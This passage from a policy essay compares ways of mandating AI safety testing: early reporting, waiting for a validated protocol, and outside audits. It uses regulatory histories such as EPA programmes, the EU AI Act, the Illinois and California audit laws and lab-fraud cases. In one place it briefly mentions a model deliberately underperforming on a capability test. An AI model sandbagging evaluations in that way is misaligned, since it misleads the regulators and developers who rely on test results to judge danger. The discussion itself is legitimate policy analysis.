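| No duty to report | 0 | −0.1 | +1.4 | Thorough test |
| Report any test you have done | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | No test |
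| Test and report | −5 | −0.3 | −0.6 | Light test |

With no duty to report, the developer runs the thorough test, because it has an 80% chance of gaining $3 million and can hide a bad result (0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4). If it must report any test it has done, as under the interim rule in Biden's executive order, the 20% chance of losing $10 million turns that expected gain into a loss (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −0.6), so it does not test. The public learns nothing, and the developer knows less than it would have without the rule.

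Supporters of reporting can reply that the law should require the test as well. Casper and colleagues propose such a duty, to "conduct and report on" risk assessments. In the example, the fine makes doing nothing too expensive, so the developer chooses the light test, which has only a 2% chance of producing a bad result and therefore costs it $0.3 million on average. Its report will be truthful but nearly always reassuring, even when the model is dangerous.

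To get the thorough test, the law would have to set a minimum standard of effort that rules out the light one. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would not harm testing if governments could regulate it perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. American bicycle makers, for example, have to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test how well a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic.

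This is the weakest point in the reporting-first position, because a minimum standard of effort is already part of a protocol. The EU's Code of Practice sets requirements for elicitation without prescribing a test, which suggests that such a standard can come before the full protocol. The California report instead mentions a reward, under which developers that do enough testing before release and publish a summary could be exempt from some mandatory accident reports. If that exemption were worth more than $0.6 million to the developer in the example, the thorough test would pay even under the "report any test" rule. But an official would still have to decide how much testing was enough.

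The size of the problem depends on how much a bad result costs the developer. If it cost less than $7 million, instead of $10 million, the developer would choose the thorough test under the "report any test" rule. Polinsky and Shavell's model concerns products that harm the people who buy them. An AI-assisted weapon would mostly harm other people, so customers might react less strongly to a bad result, although regulators might react more strongly.

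### What the position predicts

If the reporting-first position is right, mandates that began without a protocol should have several things in common:

- The early reports contain facts that regulators and outside researchers did not have, including some that embarrass the companies.
- Companies test at least as thoroughly after the duty begins as they did before.
- The reports become more detailed and more alike as companies copy each other and readers complain about gaps.
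- The regulator changes the reporting rules when the reports reveal a fault in them.
- Within a few years, someone uses the reports to write a protocol, and the regulator adopts it.

A protocol would prove the position right only if there were some sign that its developers had learned from the reports, since scientists might have developed it without them. Evidence against the position would include a decade of results that nobody can compare, a shift to lighter tests, and reports that go unread. Supporters could still argue that poor reports are better for the public than none, but they would have to give up the claim that reporting leads to a method.

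## The case for settling the method first

Supporters of settling the method first expect early reporting to produce that decade of incomparable results. They want the duty to report to begin only once a validated protocol exists, and they deny that a poor report is better than none.

### How a poor report can be worse than none

Suppose a regulator has time to inspect only one of the two developers in the earlier example, which reported 6 and 19 break-ins. It would naturally choose the second. But the first developer allowed its model only one attempt at each network, and the model might have broken into 25 with ten attempts and hacking tools. In that case, the regulator would have chosen the wrong developer by relying on the reports, while choosing at random would have given it an even chance of being right.

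Bisconti and Galisai describe a similar problem under the EU's AI Act. They argue that without standards, every company would have to invent its own way to prove that its system is adequate, and assessors would have to judge evidence that is hard to compare across companies. They want standards but do not ask to delay the law.

Having each developer invent its own test also costs money. If ten developers each spend $2 million, they spend $20 million in total on results that nobody can compare. If the regulator later adopts one of the ten tests as its protocol, the other nine developers have to pay again. A $5 million validation study would have cost a quarter of the original sum. A supporter of early reporting could reply that the ten attempts show the regulator which test works best, but three attempts might have been enough for that.

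Early figures can also lose their caveats. A developer that reports 6 break-ins may explain in a footnote that the model had one attempt at each network. Journalists and later researchers will tend to copy the number without the footnote. If the developer improves its test the following year and reports 15, the model will seem to have become much more dangerous, even if it has not changed. The developer therefore has a reason to keep the weaker test.

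### The objection to SB 1047

Critics of SB 1047, the vetoed California AI bill, argued for settling the method first. Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to the bill's sponsor in August 2024 that the science of AI safety was still at an early stage and that the bill relied on guidance that did not yet exist.

The bill's timetable supports her. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors from January 2026, but the state had until January 2027 to issue its rules for those audits. However, the final version required developers only to consider the available guidance. Its main standard was whether they had taken reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

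Another argument for settling the method first is that a court cannot enforce a duty of "reasonable care" that nobody has defined. American courts expect a regulator to give fair notice of what it will punish. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against two broadcasters because the regulator had not warned them that a fleeting expletive or a brief shot of nudity could break its rules. A developer penalised for making only one attempt at each practice network could argue that no rule had required ten.

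But courts routinely apply undefined standards. When a patient sues a surgeon for negligence, the court hears from other surgeons and decides whether the operation fell below the standard of the profession. This works because surgeons largely agree on what competent surgery looks like. AI testers agree on much less, so a court could probably punish a developer that did no testing but would struggle to judge one that tested lightly. The argument for settling the method first is therefore much stronger against a vague duty to test well than against a plain duty to disclose what was done.

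People can accept that the science is immature without concluding that the method must be settled first. Anthropic told California's legislators in 2024 that the field was too new for the state to prescribe good practice. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans, rather than wait for a protocol, and to answer for those plans if a catastrophe occurred.

### Drinking water: a method for each contaminant

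Settling the method first works well in monitoring American drinking water for contaminants that have no legal limit. Congress established the current form of this monitoring in August 1996. EPA runs it in rounds of about five years, each covering at most 30 contaminants. The monitoring rule approves methods for each chemical and sets a minimum reporting level, the smallest amount that laboratories must be able to measure and report.

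EPA sets this level according to what ordinary laboratories can do. It must be confident that at least three-quarters of the laboratories using the method could measure that amount reliably. The level does not indicate whether the amount is harmful. Under such a rule, Laboratory A from the cocoa example could not have chosen its own weak acid, and every "not detected" result would have meant the same thing.

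One example is PFOA, which belongs to a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals called PFAS. In the 2013 to 2015 monitoring round, the minimum reporting level for PFOA was 20 nanograms per litre. Better methods allowed EPA to lower it to 4 for the 2023 to 2025 round. Water containing 10 nanograms per litre would therefore have counted as a non-detect in the earlier round and as a detection in the later one.

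In 2024, EPA set a legal limit for PFOA of 4 nanograms per litre, so some of the water that had earlier tested as "not detected" was well above the new limit. The old results were still usable, because everyone knew that "not detected" meant "less than 20". A researcher who wants to know whether contamination has increased can count only the results of 20 or more in both rounds. A similar comparison of the AI developer's 6 and 15 break-ins would be possible only if the developer had also recorded how the model did on its first attempt.

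The drawback of settling the method first is that a contaminant without a method goes unmonitored. Of EPA's first 36 candidates, 24 had to wait for a method. The 2023 to 2025 monitoring round covered 29 of the thousands of PFAS that chemical companies have made. But waiting for one contaminant's method did not delay monitoring of the others.

### Thirteen years to the first test order

In the same month of 1996, Congress ordered EPA to find out which pesticides interfere with human hormones. Such chemicals, called endocrine disruptors, may contribute to infertility and some cancers. The U.S. Code's *Tolerances and exemptions for pesticide chemical residues* gave EPA two years to develop a screening programme using "appropriate validated test systems", and three years to put it into operation.

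EPA did not send out its first test orders, which covered 67 chemicals, until October 2009, according to its *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program; Tier 1 Screening Order Issuing Announcement* (2009). EPA nevertheless maintains in *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023) that it met the three-year deadline. It argues that it began implementing the programme in 1998, when it published a plan, and that the law does not say when implementation has to end.

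Most of the thirteen years went on validation. The agency's internal watchdog explains why in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls* (2011). EPA planned a first tier of 11 screening tests, to find chemicals that might interact with hormones, and a second tier to establish whether they did any harm. Each test had to go through five steps:

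1. Scientists wrote an initial protocol.
2. They refined it and checked that a single laboratory could repeat its own results.
3. Other laboratories tried the protocol, to see whether they got reliable results too.
4. Independent experts reviewed the work.
5. EPA told the public which tests it would require.

EPA expected the second and third steps to take no more than a year each. One of the 11 tests measures whether a chemical attaches to the estrogen receptor, the protein through which estrogen acts on a cell. EPA hoped to validate it from existing studies, but an expert panel found no adequately validated test of this type, according to the *Overview of Projects* from ICCVAM, the federal committee that assesses new safety-testing methods. EPA then started a study in several laboratories in August 2002 and expected to finish it by October 2004.

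The test was not ready until April 2009. Some laboratories could not produce reasonable results, equipment failed and there were problems with contracts. EPA had settled a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, by promising to validate nearly all of the first tier of tests by the end of 2003. It had to send the group regular progress reports, and in nine of the eleven on this test it moved the completion date back. A manager told the EPA Office of Inspector General that programme staff had not understood how complex validation was until years after EPA signed the settlement.

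These failures also support settling the method first. If EPA had ordered companies to use the estrogen test in 1999, it would have received results that competent laboratories could not reproduce. Some safe pesticides might have gained a reputation for disrupting hormones, and some harmful ones might have passed.

EPA also made the wait longer than the law required. Congress had required testing only for estrogen-like effects in humans, but EPA added male hormones, thyroid hormones and wildlife. It then held back the tests that were ready until the whole set was complete. The Hershberger test, which uses castrated rats to detect chemicals that mimic or block male hormones, passed expert review in September 2006, but EPA didn't order any company to use it for another three years. By contrast, EPA had started its drinking-water programme with the methods it already had.

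Validation cannot explain the slow progress after 2009. The EPA Office of Inspector General's latest review, *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021), found that EPA had screened 52 chemicals, about 4% of the 1,315 pesticides then registered. Companies had withdrawn the other 15 of the original 67. EPA had published a second list of 109 chemicals in 2013 but had not ordered any tests on them. One employee said that former leaders had told staff to act as if the programme had lost its budget, although Congress was still funding it.

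The agency also did not always follow its own rules for interpreting the results. In 2015, its scientists used published guidance to recommend further tests on 18 of the 52 chemicals, including wildlife tests on 17. Managers later re-examined the data on those 17, but not the other 35, using a new approach that had not been through public or expert review. They concluded in a draft that no wildlife tests were necessary. The EPA Office of Inspector General noted that changing the criteria after seeing the data can look biased. Having a validated laboratory test did not prevent this, because the dispute was about what the test results meant.

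The public still had some protection. By September 2009, EPA had regulated 79 pesticides because of hormonal effects found in its ordinary safety reviews. For new pesticides, those reviews have long required a two-generation reproduction study in rats, the same study that the second tier uses for male and female hormones. Even so, in 2023 EPA had adequate data on those hormones for only 86 of 403 conventional pesticides.

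Progress since then has been slow. In late 2024, EPA demanded data on another 24 chemicals (EPA, 2025). In August 2026, thirty years after the law passed, the agency's web page on the programme was still headed "Rebuilding the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program".

### Why the EU postponed some AI duties and not others

The EU recently applied the method-first position to part of its AI Act. The Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component of a medical device. For example, a company must reduce the system's risks to an acceptable level, but the Act does not define "acceptable" and leaves such details to technical standards.

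*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated 2025) traces how those standards fell behind schedule. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 30, 2025. In August 2024, the chair of the drafting committee predicted they would be ready by the end of 2025. By May 2025, the committee expected to finish most of them only after August 2, 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to begin. Missing the Commission's deadline had no automatic consequences.

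Lawmakers postponed the duties instead. Recital 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that the late standards and guidance threatened to raise compliance costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. It also cites EU countries' slowness in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. It moved the deadline from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for systems built into products that already have their own safety rules.

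It left alone the Article 55 duty to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, although that duty had no finished standard either.

| | High-risk systems | Article 55 models |
|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | Moved to December 2027 and August 2028 | August 2025, unchanged |
| Companies covered | Many, across many industries | A small number of developers |
| Main supervisors | National authorities, some of them late | The Commission's AI Office |
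| Technical standard | Requested in 2023, late | Not part of the first request |
| Substitute for a standard | None ready in time | Code of Practice, finished July 2025 |

The Code of Practice is probably the main reason for the difference, although the regulation's recitals do not explain it. Developers of general-purpose models already had a document that set out how they could comply, and recital 41 confirms that they can rely on such codes. They also had a working supervisor. The makers of high-risk systems had neither, and because they must show that a system complies before they can sell it, an unclear duty could have kept their products off the market.

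Timing probably mattered too. Article 55 had applied for almost a year, so to make it wait for a standard, lawmakers would have had to suspend a duty that companies were already carrying out. The Commission had also not included that standard in its first request.

The EU therefore accepted a rough guide in place of a validated protocol, and postponed the duties for which it had no guide. This is a weaker condition than the method-first position sets. The delay may not produce validated protocols for high-risk systems either. Pouget and colleagues observe that food safety experts can set a numerical limit for lead because they have long experience with the product, but that AI is too varied for similar limits. They expect the standards to describe procedures that depend on expert judgement. Two competent testers could therefore follow the same procedure and reach different conclusions.

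### Who controls the start date

If a duty cannot begin until a protocol exists, the people who write the protocol decide when the duty begins. In Europe, those writers often work for the companies that will have to comply. The standards bodies do not pay the experts who draft AI standards, so experts usually need an employer to cover their time and travel. According to Pouget and colleagues, critics complain that wealthy technology companies dominate the process as a result. The drafts also need consensus, so a determined objector can slow them down. A company that expects to spend $4 million a year on compliance saves that amount for every year of delay.

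There is little evidence that companies delayed the AI standards on purpose. European standards for medical devices and radio equipment were also late, and a shortage of volunteers in an unsettled field could explain the delay. In the endocrine programme, EPA ran the validation itself and still took a decade, so keeping regulated companies out of work on the protocol does not guarantee speed.

However, companies can influence the timetable without writing the protocol. In 2002, chemical manufacturers told EPA that customers might stop buying their products if the agency published its list of chemicals for screening too early. EPA thought this fear had no scientific basis, but it postponed the list, partly because the public might misunderstand it. In 1999, Lynn Goldman, who had chaired EPA's advisory committee on the programme, had warned that some parties wanted the process to go as slowly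 as possible and that test validation could go on forever.

A law can limit this power by giving the regulator a fallback. The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" that serve as official guidance until a standard is ready. But this fallback works only if the Commission uses it, and recital 40 lists the lack of common specifications among the reasons for the postponement.

A fixed start date is another safeguard. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The European Parliament and the member states dropped that condition and kept only the dates, so the drafting committee can no longer influence when the duties start.

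If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the EU will have to enforce the duties without them or postpone again. Companies have already seen it postpone once, so they have less reason to prepare and their experts have less reason to hurry. The drinking-water programme has mostly avoided this problem. EPA both approves the methods and sets the timetable. If a contaminant has no method yet, EPA leaves it for a later round and goes ahead with the rest of the monitoring.

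## The case for leaving the method open and checking the work from outside

Supporters of leaving the method open would require developers to use state-of-the-art tests, explain in writing why they chose them, and have a qualified outsider check the work. They don't aim for the mandate to end up with a protocol, as do both supporters of early reporting and supporters of settling the method first.

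### Regulating how firms plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) provides the best-known theory behind this position. A regulator can tell firms what equipment to use, or it can limit the result, such as the amount of soot a chimney may emit. It can also require firms to study their own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. Under a rule of this last kind, American seafood processors must identify the points where their product could become unsafe, set limits at those points, such as a cooking temperature, and record whether they stayed within them.

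Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning rules suit industries where firms differ too much to use a single technique and the government cannot easily measure results. AI development has both features. Under such a rule, the cocoa seller who used Laboratory A would have had to explain how one scoop could represent ten sacks.

They also see a serious difficulty, because a regulator that does not know enough to write a test may not know enough to recognise a bad plan. The evidence on whether planning rules work is mildly encouraging. Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared factories in American states that required pollution-prevention plans with factories in other states. Toxic releases fell further where plans were required, but the effect lasted only about six years. The factories reported their own releases and were allowed to estimate them, so some of the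 fall may not have been real.

Another objection to a duty to follow the "state of the art" is that nobody can look up what it requires. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar complaint in 1978, in a case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The law required whatever precautions the state of science and technology demanded, without listing them. The court upheld it, reasoning that legislators could not keep a list up to date and that open wording would protect people better as knowledge advanced. But a German reactor operator needed a licence, so it learned what the standard meant before it started up, whereas an AI developer may learn only after its model is on the market.

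### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms in 1992, four years after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator must persuade the regulator that it has found and controlled the main hazards, and the operator chooses the evidence.

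Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to AI in *Safety Cases*. They describe four kinds of argument a developer could make: that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

The developer that reported 6 break-ins might argue that its model is unable to help an amateur hack a hospital. It would have to defend at least four claims:

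1. The forty practice networks are no harder to break into than a real hospital's network.
2. The testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would.
3. The model did not deliberately do badly on the test.
4. A model that breaks into only 6 of the forty networks would be of little use to an amateur.

A reviewer would reject the second claim because the testers made only one attempt at each network, which the reviewer could spot without a protocol. If hackers later invent a better technique, the claim fails again and the developer has to repeat the test.

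But a safety case can also just defend a conclusion its authors reached in advance. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. An independent adviser had endorsed their work without checking it properly. The open-method position relies on the same two safeguards that failed here, a reasoned argument and an outside reviewer.

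### What a good audit would involve

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) present the fullest plan for outside checking of AI developers. They argue that publishing more information cannot create justified trust, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. An auditor could see those details and publish a conclusion.

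Under their plan, auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods. They should also be able to set their own measures, not just confirm that a company ran the tests it chose. An auditor could therefore decide that one attempt at each practice network was too few and require ten.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, for advanced AI in general. They want the leading developers to soon reach the second, where auditors have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

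They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since a change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could expect to do the auditing, so they have an interest in the plan as well as expertise. Casper and Bommasani, who made the case for early reporting, also co-wrote the paper. The two positions are compatible, since a government can require reports now and have outsiders check them.

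### Illinois: auditing compliance without testing the model

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require outside checks of AI developers. The Illinois House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

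The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience working with experts in the safety of these models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

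That report must assess the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The law does not require the auditor to test a model. Akerman, a law firm, compares this approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it.

A compliance auditor would pass the developer that promised one attempt at each practice network, kept that promise and reported that the model broke into 6 networks. An evaluator who tested the model more thoroughly might get it to break into 19. Both reports would be accurate, but only the evaluator's would give the public much information about the danger.

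The compliance audit is still useful because it should catch a developer that promises ten attempts and makes one, or that leaves out its worst results. California has no systematic way to catch either. But Illinois has adopted only the outside check and doesn't require developers to use state-of-the-art tests or to justify a weak one. The EU's Code of Practice requires both, so it is closer to the full open-method position.

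### California: approving the checkers first

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026 that set rules for the people who check AI systems but do not require any developer to hire them.

SB 813 concerns "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI models. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for approving these organisations. Applicants must state which benchmarks, measures and methods they would use, so the state will review methods without prescribing one. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

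*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone must register before selling or carrying out an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors must explain the basis for any claim that their protocols are accurate or valid, disclose what an audit did not cover and keep their evidence for ten years. They must also follow widely recognised standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

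| Scheme | Who must use it | What the outsider checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Compliance with the law and internal controls | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Risks of AI models, by methods the outsider proposes | Approval criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors, who must register | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | January 2029 |
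| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, with exceptions | The model itself | August 2025 |

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version of the bill under which a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and perhaps to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case.

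A later draft would have created a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards, one for legal compliance and one for best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the necessary expertise in every industry that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped the commission and both tiers.

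### A duty that precedes its profession

The main objection to the Illinois law is that it requires audits before there are any auditors, which extends the method-first position from tests to auditors. In *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, argues that no recognised standards, certification or methods exist for auditing the safety of the most capable models, and that companies cannot hire "non-existent auditors". It wanted the state to commission a study and delay any audit duty until the foundations were in place.

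James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company, support the Illinois law but acknowledge in The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) that it "describes a profession that does not exist". Large accounting firms know how to check whether an organisation follows its own rules, but they would have to add expertise in AI safety. Specialist evaluation laboratories have that expertise, but they test models and do not certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers that could disqualify them.

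Evaluators can find it difficult to stay independent of a company even without a formal relationship with it. METR, an evaluation organisation, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI when it investigated an attack involving OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Few evaluators could easily replace that much support.

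The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. The objection is also weaker against the audit Illinois requires than against the one Brundage and colleagues want. Accountants already have standards for checking whether a company did what it promised, and a large accounting firm could probably apply them to an AI developer's framework by 2028. It would have much more trouble judging whether the framework's tests were any good.

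The Malackowskis compare the Illinois law with the American securities acts of 1933 and 1934, which required independent auditors and helped build a profession around them. But in the sequence they describe, the profession forms after someone invents a way to measure a new technology. Illinois has asked for the profession before the measurement is settled. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations.

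Other governments may fill some of the gaps. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In Congress, a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would have a federal centre license verification organisations and require large developers to hire one twice a year. Anthropic's position has also changed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In 2024 the company wanted to develop outside testing gradually, through prototypes. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers, and regulators to block models that failed to meet high safety standards.

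### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Using an outside laboratory has failed badly before. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Northbrook, Illinois, tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals. The manufacturers paid for the studies and sent the results to US regulators. By the 1970s the company was one of the largest such laboratories in the country.

In 1976, Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), became suspicious of a laboratory's report on a long rat study of the anti-inflammatory drug naproxen. He visited the laboratory and asked for the original records. Many entries were marked "TBD", which meant "too badly decomposed". A faulty watering system had soaked the room where the animals lived, and many rats had died. Investigators later found that staff had replaced dead animals without recording it and had reported results for tests that nobody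 had done. In 1983, a jury convicted three former laboratory employees of fraud.

American and Canadian regulators audited the laboratory's studies and found most of them invalid. Published accounts give either 618 of 867 (71%) or 594 of 801 (74%). The auditors concentrated on studies that mattered for product approval, so the failure rate may not apply to all of the laboratory's work. The invalid studies left regulators with no reliable evidence of whether the products were safe or dangerous, and manufacturers had to repeat many of the tests.

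A stricter protocol would not have prevented this, because the staff were not following the one they had. Gross found the problem by comparing a polished report with the raw records, which supports the case for outside checking. But Industrial Bio-Test was an outside laboratory whose clients benefited from clean results, and it operated for more than twenty years before a regulator looked closely.

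Someone therefore has to review the auditors' work, and that reviewer needs the original records. Illinois has no licensing board for AI auditors. Its audit provisions give the auditor access to necessary materials but do not require a developer to keep the logs of each test. If a developer has deleted the runs in which its model did the most damage, the auditor may have only the report to review.

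### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, published in December 1978 and effective the following June. EPA adopted similar rules in 1983. A laboratory must write a plan before a study begins and put one named scientist in charge. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people doing the study, inspects the work as it proceeds. The laboratory must keep its raw data, and government inspectors can examine them.

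Good Laboratory Practice rules require the study plan to state the test method, but they do not specify which animal to use, how many or for how long. For many common safety studies, regulators cover these choices in separate guidelines. Good Laboratory Practice is therefore a working example of one half of the open-method position, because it governs how a laboratory carries out and records a test without settling what the test should be.

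A similar rule for AI would make a developer write down the number of attempts and the tools before testing, then keep a log of every run. The developer could still plan a single attempt at each network, but could no longer run the whole test five times, report the lowest score and delete the rest.

### The bisphenol A dispute

A rule about records can still favour particular tests. Bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics and food-can linings, weakly imitates the hormone estrogen. By 2008, academic laboratories had published many animal studies that reported harm at low doses. But in a draft assessment that August, the FDA judged ordinary exposure safe, relying mainly on two large industry-funded studies that had followed Good Laboratory Practice. In October, the agency's outside advisers criticised it for excluding so much of the other research.

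Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) criticized this preference in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data*. They argued that compliance with the rules shows that a laboratory kept proper records, but not that its test could detect the effect in question. One of the two studies used a strain of rat that, according to its critics, responds weakly to estrogen. University laboratories seldom follow the rules, which are expensive and designed for routine testing, so regulators were discounting newer and more sensitive methods.

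Rochelle Tyl, who had led both industry-funded studies, replied later that year in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation and Risk Assessment*. She pointed out that many of the academic studies used few animals or a single dose, and that some injected the chemical although people mostly swallow it. Other laboratories had often failed to reproduce the findings. She argued that exploratory research is good at suggesting possible dangers, but that regulators need large studies with several doses and records they can inspect, a reasonable demand after Industrial Bio-Test.

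Both sides had a point, because a study can have either good records or a sensitive test without the other. US government agencies tried to get both in a joint project that began in 2012. A government laboratory ran a large rat study under Good Laboratory Practice and shared animals and tissue with university teams, who applied their own methods. When the main results came out in 2018, the FDA concluded that they supported its view that current uses were safe. Several of the academic scientists concluded the opposite, citing effects at the lowest dose.

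European regulators eventually gave the academic work more weight. In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake of bisphenol A from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. It based the new figure on a change that university researchers had reported in the immune cells of mice. Germany's risk assessment institute disagreed and proposed a limit a thousand times higher.

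Approved AI auditors could gain the same kind of advantage over university researchers who find a better way to draw out a model's abilities. California already gives special weight to one professional credential. Under AB 1405, a licensed accountant's report meets the state's content rules if it covers the required subjects and follows the accounting profession's standards. Those standards cover evidence and independence in detail, but they don't specify how many attempts a model should get at a practice network.

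## What firms report when no method is prescribed

All three positions depend on a guess about what companies do when a law requires them to report a figure but lets them choose the method. Three American mandates have lasted long enough to test it. Factories have estimated their toxic releases since 1987, cannabis growers have chosen which laboratories test their crops, and developers of self-driving cars counted, for more than a decade, an event that each company could interpret differently.

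### Toxic releases: estimates in place of measurements

The Toxics Release Inventory is the public register that EPA compiles from the forms factories file under the 1986 law. Factories may report estimates, so they can complete the form without measuring their chimney emissions.

Suppose a plant's records show that it bought 100,000 pounds of solvent in a year and that 96,000 left in products and waste drums. The plant reports that the other 4,000 evaporated. If it really bought 102,000 pounds, then 6,000 evaporated, and a 2% error in the purchase records led the plant to leave out a third of the release. The plant could instead multiply its purchases by an emission factor, which is an average loss rate for similar equipment. A factor of 5% gives 5,000 pounds. If an engineer decides the next year that 2% suits the equipment better, the plant reports 2,000. Both reports are lawful and honest,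 but together they show a 60% drop in releases when actual releases haven't changed.

The releases that plants reported nationwide fell by 46% between 1988 and 1995. To find out how much of the decline was real, the Hampshire Research Institute telephoned plants and asked what explained their figures. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?*, used the survey to separate changes in operations and production from changes that existed only on paper. A plant makes a paper change if, for example, it reclassifies a solvent as recovered within the process and so stops reporting it as waste. Lower production does reduce pollution, but only until production rises again.

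The survey relied on the plants' own explanations. Staff had a reason to describe a reduction as genuine, so their explanations are more convincing when they admitted that a reduction was only on paper than when they claimed it was real.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported to the inventory with concentrations measured by EPA's pollution monitors. Large reported drops in emissions did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations. A mismatch at one monitor proves little, because the monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and smaller businesses and may be upwind of the plant. It is harder to attribute the mismatch to these causes when it recurs across many places.

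They also checked the figures' first digits for signs of guessing. In many sets of figures that range widely in size, the share starting with the digit *d* is about log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), a pattern known as Benford's law. About 30% of the figures start with 1, 8% with 5 and under 5% with 9. For example, a quantity growing at a steady percentage rate has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 but grow by only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so it spends much longer starting with a 1 than with a 9. People who make up numbers seldom reproduce this pattern.

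De Marchi and Hamilton expected plants' reports for a chemical to follow a declining pattern of this kind if the monitor readings did. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow it. Both chemicals were heavily regulated, so plants had more reason than usual to care how their figures looked.

But unusual digits are evidence that plants guessed, which the law allows, and not necessarily that they lied. A plant that honestly rounds its best estimate to 500 pounds reports the same figure as one that makes the number up. EPA's form has also let plants tick a range for small releases, and anyone who replaces "500 to 999" with its midpoint, about 750, adds another figure starting with 7.

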